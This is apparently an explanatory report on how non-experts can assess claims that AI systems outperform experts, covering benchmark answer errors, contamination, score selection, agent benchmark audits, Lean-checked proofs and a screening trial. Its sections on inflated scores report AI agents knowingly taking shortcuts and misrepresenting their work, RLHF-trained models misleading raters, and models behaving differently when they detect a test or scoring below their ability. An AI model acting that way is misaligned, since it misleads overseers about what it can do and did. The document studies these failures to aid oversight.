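The GPQA result is close to a direct measurement of how badly novices check expert answers. The non-experts were shown the correct answer alongside three wrong ones and usually could not pick it out. GPQA is hard by design, and people would surely do better on questions that a good search can settle. An overseer today could also ask a chatbot for help, although she would then be relying on one AI system to check another.

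Many developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. The expert checkers therefore score 100% on the subset by definition, so the original human scores are useless as a baseline for it, and getting one requires testing new people.

### Are the reference answers right?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions from nearly 1,000 subject experts, offered prizes for good ones and kept only those that leading AI models failed. In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 had the best score on the full set, 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

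The 8% was low partly because the makers chose questions that models at the time failed, and those models would do badly on such a test however able they were. The rise to 74.2% is still very large, though tools may account for some of it. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from an independent testing firm, gives 55.5% for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Because the model and the tester both differ, we can't tell from the two figures how much the tools added.

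It is also unclear whose scores to compare these with. A single expert would probably answer nearly every question outside their own field incorrectly, so a system can outperform every individual on HLE without outperforming any of them in their specialty. The question writers as a group would score close to 100%, but only because they wrote the reference answers.

Some of those answers are wrong. Reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Keeping only the questions that models failed then increased the share of wrong answers, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers, and the models get 70% of the other 950 right and never give the same wrong answer as the question writer. The filter removes those 665 questions and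 keeps 285 sound ones along with all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong reference answers rises from 5% to about 15%.

Several groups have tried to measure the real share:

- FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research, checked the chemistry and biology questions against published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers.
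- Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. An expert who disagrees with an answer may of course be the one who is mistaken.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used experts and AI models to check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain.

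Many of Zhai and colleagues' revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the questions whose wording or answer they changed, and 10 points on the whole text-only set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up roughly a quarter of the set (10/38). Most of the other models' gains give a similar figure.

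One of the revised questions is about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because different calculations on the chip produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, which shows how hard it can be to settle whether a reference answer is wrong.

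The corrections also changed which model ranked first on the questions with revised wording or answers. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 20% before the revision, and GPT-5.2 led with 52% after it. On the full set, the top three models stayed in the same order, but the gap between first and third shrank from 7 points to 5.

The revised scores warrant some caution. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops some of the models they tested, and they used AI models to flag suspicious questions. Human experts made the final decisions. But a question looks more suspicious when the models disagree with its reference answer, so this process may be better at finding errors that lower AI scores than errors that raise them.

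In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index of model capabilities with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis says it gives each model one attempt per question and no tools, and has another language model judge whether the reply matches the reference answer. HLE-Diamond scores therefore can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, which a system with tools scored on different questions.

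### How wrong answers hide or invent superiority

If 10% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Near that cap, good and very good systems get similar scores. In a comparison with people, the wrong reference answers favor whichever side more often makes the same mistakes as the question writers.

Take a test with 500 questions, of which 450 have right reference answers and 50 have wrong ones. Suppose that anyone who does not give the wrong reference answer to one of the 50 faulty questions answers it correctly. Here are two invented comparisons:

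| | Matches on the 450 sound questions | Matches on the 50 faulty questions | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI system | 450 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| First group of people | 430 | 30 | 92% | 90% |
| Second AI system | 430 | 40 | 94% | 88% |
| Second group of people | 440 | 0 | 88% | 98% |

In the first comparison, the AI system never makes a mistake but scores lower than the people, because the people share a misconception with the question writers. In the second, the AI system has picked up the writers' errors, perhaps from the same textbooks or because the answers leaked into its training data. It scores 6 points higher than the people but is actually 10 points less accurate. An overseer should also be suspicious of its 94% score, because a system can exceed the 90% cap on this test only by giving wrong answers that match the reference answers.

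Experts disputed 15.4% of the answers in HLE's answer key. If all of those answers were wrong, and Fable 5.2 never matched one of them, then its score of 74.2% would mean that it got about 88% of the remaining questions right. Much of the gap between 74.2% and 100% may therefore be due to errors in the test rather than errors by the system.

Benchmarks stop being useful when most systems score near the top. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it, scoring so high that it no longer separated them well. Near the top, a one- or two-point difference between a system and a group of experts may depend more on the reference answers than on which is more competent.

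### Could the difference be luck?

Suppose an AI system scores 90% on a test of 500 questions, and a panel of people that gives one answer per question scores 87%. If the test's makers had written a different 500 questions, both scores would have been slightly different.

Consider first the case where the system and the panel answered separate sets of 500 questions. A score *p* on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is roughly how far it typically lies from the score on an endlessly long test. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors:

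√(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.87 × 0.13/500) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this standard error, or about 4 points. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points in the system's favour to 1 point in the panel's, so the result does not establish that the system is better.

Now suppose they answered the same 500 questions, with these results:

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
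|---|---|---|
| AI right | 415 | 35 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 30 |

The scores are still 90% and 87%. But the 415 questions that both got right and the 30 that both got wrong are no help in deciding which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 55. If the system and the panel were equally good, each of these 55 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test divides the difference between the two counts by its standard deviation under that assumption:

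*z* = (35 − 20)/√(35 + 20) = 15/7.42 ≈ 2.0.

By convention, a *z* above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Two equally good candidates would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time by this formula, or about 6% by an exact coin-toss calculation, so the result is borderline. It is still stronger evidence than before, because when both candidates answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. This reduces the 95% margin from about 4 points to about 3.

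An overseer therefore needs to ask the developer for the results on each question, or at least the four counts in the table. Many developers may not have done any such calculation. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Neither calculation accounts for chance in which people were tested. Suppose the 87% is instead the average score of five doctors, and scores across the profession have a standard deviation of 6 points. The choice of doctors then adds a standard error of 6/√5 ≈ 2.7 points, more than the 2.0 points from the questions in the first calculation. To reduce this error, the testers would have to recruit more doctors rather than write more questions.

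Statistical significance doesn't protect against wrong reference answers either. The system leads by 15 questions here, and if 3% of the reference answers are wrong, that is also 15 questions.

### What a sound result supports

A sound benchmark result supports the conclusion that a system does better than the people it was compared with on similar tasks scored the same way. Each GPQA question has four options, one of them correct, so outperforming experts on the benchmark is good evidence that a system can choose between proposed answers to a hard science question. It is much weaker evidence that the system can tell which questions are worth asking, or notice when none of the proposed answers is right.

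A high score on "Humanity's Last Exam" is evidence that a system can answer expert-level academic questions. The benchmark's name suggests that a system that passes needs no further testing. The title of the paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, is a better description of what the score shows. A hospital deciding whether to let such a system choose treatments would still need to see how well it chooses them.

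## How test scores are inflated and how to detect it

A benchmark score can rise because a system has become more able, or because of measurement gaming, which means raising the score without raising the ability it should reflect. Suppose a vocabulary test uses 100 words picked at random from a dictionary of 20,000. A pupil who knows 60 of them probably knows about 12,000 words in the dictionary. If the pupil gets the list and memorises the other 40, they have learned only 40 words, but their score rises to 100, which would normally indicate that they know all 20,000.

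Score inflation is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) uses the popular version, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A test score depends on ability, but also on familiarity with the questions, luck, the style of the answers and gaps in the scoring rule. As long as nobody acts on the score, a higher one usually indicates more ability. Once developers choose between versions of a system by their scores, or train a system to score higher, they favour whatever raises the score, even if they don't intend to, and familiarity with the questions is often easier to increase than ability. Usually some of the improvement is real, so an overseer needs to know how much.

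### Leaked questions

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens. When developers collect text from the web, they pick up the test's own files, and they also pick up blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The question-and-answer sets they use for later training may contain similar items, and some developers add test questions on purpose. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem, because a paraphrase can still give away the answer.

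In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked for leaked test questions in four base models, which are models that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers, and reproduced a spelling mistake from one of the original questions. Across all its output, it reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, 80% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems and 35% of GPQA's science questions, each with its answer.

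ERNIE had the highest average score of the four models across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question as wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. The averages of the DeepSeek and Tencent models fell by no more than 1.5 points.

The adjustment is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question even if it has seen it before. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the questions showed no sign of a leak, so ERNIE must have answered 17.2/19.9 = 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. Either the leak added only a few points to the score, or ERNIE had also memorised leaked questions that the researchers did not detect. An overseer who has proof of a leak therefore has good reason to distrust a score, but can't tell from that proof what the score should have been.

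A better way to measure the effect is to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones. The MaxxBench benchmark changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an older test. When Qin and colleagues tested models on both versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

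Some of that drop could be because the changed tasks are harder. To rule this out, testers can give both sets to programmers who have seen neither. If the programmers do about equally well on both while the system's score falls by 16 points, the system probably did better on the originals because it had seen them before.

Another sign of a leak is a correct answer to a question that doesn't contain enough information to answer it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, a system has to fix a fault, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a specific name, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written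 reasoning mentioned the setting's name and roughly which later release of the software had introduced it.

Those 31 tasks are worth about 6 points of the total score. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

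Even if the questions stay secret, a developer can test many versions of a system and publish only the highest score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each would score 90% on an endlessly long test. Each takes its own set of 400 questions, which gives its score a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/400) = 1.5 points. Some versions will be lucky and others unlucky. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true level, and 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points. The more versions a developer tests, the bigger the inflation:

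| Equal versions tested | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Inflation of the published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.0 points |

If all the versions took the same 400 questions, the inflation would be smaller, because an unusually easy set would raise every score together.

The last row of the table uses 27 because Meta tested 27 private versions on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in 2025, according to Singh and colleagues. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test many versions privately and withhold the weaker scores. To show how this can inflate scores, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and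 four other models ranked between them.

Arena, as the operators now call themselves, replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true but a weak defence, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena says Singh and colleagues chose the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. As a rough check, the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If these were the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 10, and the best of ten identical copies would gain about 15 points through luck, which is much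 closer to Arena's estimate. Real versions also differ in quality, so Arena is right that testing several can help a developer find a better one.

Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and withdraw them. But Arena now labels a score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This is a good remedy for luck, because a version that won by luck should fall back towards its true level when new voters judge it. Such a fall is also the main sign that somebody selected the version for its score.

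### Answers that please the raters

When people's votes determine a score, a system can raise its score by being persuasive as well as by being right. Raters may prefer a reply because it is long, neatly laid out or confident. The problem is worst on questions the raters can't check. If skilled non-experts with web access mostly fail to pick the correct answer to a GPQA question, their votes on answers to such questions will depend heavily on how convincing each answer sounds.

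In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The raters had only a few minutes to check each answer. After the training, they approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

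Singh and colleagues similarly found that training a model on data from Chatbot Arena helped it win comparisons but improved it little on other tasks. A version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the leaderboard. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, the model won 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

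Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena's leaderboard. Arena said that Meta had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then arranged to test the version that Meta had released to the public.

Testers can check whether a system has become more accurate or only more pleasing by having specialists use known answers to grade the replies that people voted on. If the system gets more votes but its grades don't rise, the improvement is mostly in presentation.

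### Passing without doing the task

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A program usually scores the result, and it can check only what its programmers thought to check. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor to look for loopholes in ten popular agent benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Agents may not use these loopholes in normal testing, so the next step is to look at how they passed.

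When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation.

Some of the broken tasks accept incomplete work, which raises scores, but more of them fail correct work. The human review found that 34.1% of all tasks were broken, including 9.4% where the main fault was a test that checked too little. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, have faults that mostly make correct work fail. A system that did only correct work and never guessed an unstated requirement would therefore score roughly 75%. The 80.3% score is higher than that, which is suspicious but not conclusive, because a capable system will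 guess some of the requirements.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro and four other benchmarks. It recorded a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade, or had misrepresented its work. The most common shortcut on SWE-Bench Pro was finding the reference solution in the project's stored history.

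| Model | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that Fable 5.1 was the worse programmer, when it may have stopped copying the solutions. The models did not all have the same tools and internet access, so the percentages apply only to these runs and don't fairly rank the models' honesty.

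Language models made most of the judgements in this audit. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on the detailed labels for 31, and the automated process gave the same labels for all 31. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and leaves out the eight harder runs, where the researchers disagreed.

Other tests have produced much lower rates. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past runs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that agents had succeeded by cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. They describe these figures as lower bounds. Since the rate varies so much between tests and models, an overseer can't correct an agent's score by subtracting a standard amount.

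Sometimes the people who submit a system to a benchmark are the ones who cheat. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed one company's agent because it contained encrypted solutions.

The surest way to detect a shortcut is to read the record of what the agent did, but that usually takes expertise. An overseer without that expertise can ask what an agent that does nothing would score. Kang's *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* describes such an agent outscoring OpenAI's o3-mini on a benchmark called TAU-bench. An overseer can tell from this result that the scoring is flawed without understanding the tasks.

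### Behaving differently in a test

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers have found that some AI models can also detect a test and behave differently during it. If a system follows instructions more carefully when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it does in everyday work.

A system can also score below its ability. This can mislead an overseer just as badly, for example if she concludes from a low score that human reviewers can still catch its mistakes. In both cases, the sign is a gap between results on an obvious test and results on similar tasks that look like ordinary work. A small gap is weaker evidence of an accurate score than it seems, because the system may have recognised both sets of tasks as tests.

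### Who stood to gain?

An overseer usually can't tell whether a model has memorised a test, but she can often find out who had a reason to want a high score. Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier kinds of evidence for a novice to get. He thinks that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in a rival, and nothing else to go on, she is justified in trusting the rival more.

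The human precedent is the gap between company-sponsored and nonprofit cancer drug studies (5% against 38% unfavourable). A gap like this could arise without a single false figure if companies chose flattering comparisons or left disappointing results unpublished. AI developers can do the same with benchmarks, so an overseer should ask four questions about any score:

- Who built the test? They chose the tasks, and may have chosen ones that suit their own system.
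- Who ran it? They decided on the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts.
- Who paid for it? The testers may hope that the same client will hire them again.
- Who published it? They could have left out other results.

Both sides of a dispute often have something to gain. The paper discloses that several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Chatbot Arena, and Arena has a reputation to protect. In such cases, the most useful facts are those neither side denies. Here, both agree that developers tested several versions privately and that identical copies of a model received different scores.

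People are also more believable when they publish something that makes them look worse. OpenAI did so when it retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, although this did the company little harm, since its competitors could no longer use their scores either.

Goldman is more worried about a bias that affects a whole field, because then the other experts a novice might consult are biased too. He suggests researchers who compete for funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. In AI, developers benefit from impressive scores, and the makers of a benchmark benefit when people talk about it. Companies that sell audits, however, have an incentive to find faults.

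### Countermeasures, and what a novice can confirm

**Held-out questions.** Testers can keep the questions secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but releases only sample questions that are not part of the test. However, outsiders then can't repeat the test or look for wrong reference answers. Secrecy also weakens with use, because testing a model that runs on a company's computers means sending that company the questions.

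A novice who can't confirm that questions have stayed secret can still check whether the test was published after the model finished training. If a medical board publishes an examination in June and the developer finished training the model in May, the model can't have trained on that examination. The novice should also check that the system had no web access during the test. New examinations often reuse old questions, so the model may still have trained on some of them.

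**Tests declared in advance.** Before anyone sees a result, the testers can publish which tests they will run, on which version of the system, and how many attempts they will allow. A novice can then check whether any declared test is missing from the published results. But a developer could run 20 tests privately and declare only the 5 that went well. Singh and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which Chatbot Arena would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once. A novice would still have to trust the operators to apply these rules.

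Five tests are harder to game than one, and a novice can easily see whether a system is ahead on all of them. Using several tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. ERNIE's average covered 20 benchmarks, and the leaks still put it in first place. A secret test, specialists' marks and results from real use would be a better combination than 20 public benchmarks, because a leak or a persuasive style is unlikely to raise all three.

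**Access for independent testers.** Outsiders can find leaks and shortcuts if developers let them examine the system and the records of its runs. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that published records let outsiders later assess how a loophole had affected the SWE-bench leaderboard. Testers who want to protect their questions can release the records for only a representative sample of tasks. A novice who can't interpret the records can still look up who examined them, who paid for the work and whether the testers were free to publish without the developer's approval.

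## Outcomes that non-experts can check

A novice who relies on a benchmark score also relies on the people who wrote the reference answers. But anyone outdoors can check an eclipse prediction by seeing whether the sun goes dark. Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, and he uses them as his main reply to scepticism about the novice/expert problem.

Goldman argues that novices can check an expert's record by using statements that are esoteric (only experts can judge them) when made but later become exoteric (anyone can judge them). Novices can't tell whether answers that are still esoteric were right, and it is hard to see how a record of answers that anybody could always check would show expertise. In 2000, for example, ordinary people could only guess whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day everyone there will know.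 If an astronomer gets such predictions right again and again, a novice can infer that she has some way of knowing that most people lack, without learning what it is.

Non-experts can also check repairs. Most people can't say what will fix a broken air conditioner, but they can tell when it is running again. Goldman adds that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. Most colds go away within two weeks without treatment, so most patients of a quack who treats only colds would recover even if the treatment did nothing.

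Luck is another worry, but Goldman points out that many questions have too many possible answers for guessing to work. A doctor picks one medicine from tens of thousands. Someone guessing at random gets ten yes-or-no questions right one time in 1,024, which is more often than they would pick the one right medicine out of 10,000. (Few quacks guess at random, of course. One who always prescribes the most popular drug will do much better than that.)

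Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally get such records. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Overseers of AI systems are often better placed, because they can give the system a task and see the result.

### Hard to find, easy to check

Non-experts can check some answers immediately. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 works, no matter who found the numbers or how.

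Only specialists used to be able to check mathematical proofs. Now a computer program can check a proof written in a suitable language, and in autumn 2026 AI systems produced many proofs in that form. One of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science had relied on.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have *n* on-off switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on", and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets them all. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but with 100 switches there are about 10³⁰ settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can do fundamentally better than exponential search, meaning that there is some constant *c* greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*)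 steps in the worst case.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a constant factor in the exponent and some smaller terms, it is

2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

Here the exponent is *n* multiplied by log log *n* / √log *n* instead of by *c*. With logarithms to base 2, that factor is 0.75 when *n* is 2⁶⁴, 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and 0.31 when *n* is 2¹⁰²⁴. It shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* that a defender of ETH could name.

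Anthropic's AI found a refutation too. Hardly any overseer could judge either paper by reading it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. But both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language so exact that a program can check every step against fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation, and it is as thorough at the end of a long proof as at the start.

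In principle, then, an overseer can check the proof by running the program, though she may need a bigger computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and that his machine ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code ran only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

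Lean can also have bugs, and Buzzard mentions one that affected the soundness of its checking. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had heard that such bugs seem to show up only in examples built to exploit them. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might build such an example. Agents have exploited loopholes in benchmarks, so the worry is reasonable. But the first reader thought it more likely that someone had typed in the wrong theorem.

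### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. It can't confirm that the statement means what its author intended.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement but would reject any attempted proof, which would reveal the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally typed that *n* must be both greater than 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

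A Lean file can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For around 38 of these (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a novice who heard that the papers "come with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

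For ETH, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*. The factor that replaces *c* still shrinks to zero, so the weaker version also refutes ETH. Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, confirmed this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calling the formal statement a correct version of the intended result with a weaker bound.

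Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, but according to Novaknown, Anthropic's paper says that AI models compared the formal version with the printed one. Novaknown's headline makes this sound worse than it is, because Lean, which is not a copy of Claude, checked the proof itself. Copies of the same AI checked whether the Lean version matched the paper, and a misunderstanding they all share could survive that check. Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that people could read it, and at least one volunteer has done so, though he didn't compare it with the paper. Another independent checker, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both companies' Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine while the papers described an ordinary computer. On 6 November, he reported checks closing that gap.

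Sometimes a trusted statement already exists. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the theorem in its Fermat proof matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Axiom Math had no trusted statement to compare with when it produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of mathematical objects called finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If a definition were wrong, a real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept a proof of it.

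People can also check a result by proving it again in their own way. Fortnow lists two simpler proofs of the ETH refutation that researchers posted within days. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own. A novice can't follow these proofs either, but she can see that specialists now have versions short enough to read.

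### How far success in mathematics reaches

A checked proof does not show who had the ideas. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, was also checked in Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians found the solution. Fortnow adds that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced progress with Levent Alpöge hours earlier, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. The argument over credit does not affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters for the claim that AI is better than mathematicians, because choosing a promising approach is a large part of a mathematician's work.

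A proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. One valid proof is enough to establish a theorem, but the number of failures matters a lot to an overseer with a problem of her own. She can learn little about the success rate from 722 papers unless she knows how many problems OpenAI tried and how it chose them.

There is also reason to expect AI systems to be unusually good at mathematics, where programs can check their work. A system that writes a thousand bad proofs and one good one can use Lean to find the good one and publish only that. Developers can also train systems on problems that a program can mark. A system that gives a thousand pieces of legal advice has no comparable way to find the sound one. Success in mathematics is therefore much weaker evidence of what a system can do without a checker than of what it can do with one.

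The ETH result is narrow even within computing. Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. Fortnow notes that it also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The result therefore gives a delivery company no reason to infer that the AI would plan its routes better.

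### Trials against experts

No program can mark a radiologist's answers, but non-experts can check them against patients' later diagnoses. Comparing results fairly is difficult, because one hospital may see sicker patients than another. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes the same difficulty with mechanics. If your mechanic recommends new brake pads more often than your friends' mechanics do, he may be dishonest, or you may drive on steeper hills. To find out, someone would have to assign a large number of drivers to mechanics at random.

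A Swedish trial did this for breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the highest-risk ones. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is standard.

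| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The second row contains the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some grew quickly, and others were visible on the mammogram but missed. Non-experts can't recognize such a miss until the woman gets her diagnosis.

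The AI group's share reached 80.5% mostly because screening found more cancers, and only a little because there were fewer interval cancers. If the group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its share would still have been 338/431 = 78.4%. Because the researchers assigned women at random, the groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have harmed anyone. Both kinds raise the share found at screening.

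Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, each of the 175 interval cancers would have been about equally likely to occur in either group, and chance alone would produce a gap of 11 or more over 40% of the time. The trial is better evidence that AI support is not much worse than the standard procedure, which is what the researchers designed it to test. That finding is still valuable because false alarms were no more common with AI, and earlier results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

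A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial and decided whether to call the woman back. The result supports replacing some second readings with AI, but a hospital that wanted to replace the remaining radiologist would need evidence from a different trial.

### Driving and forecasting records

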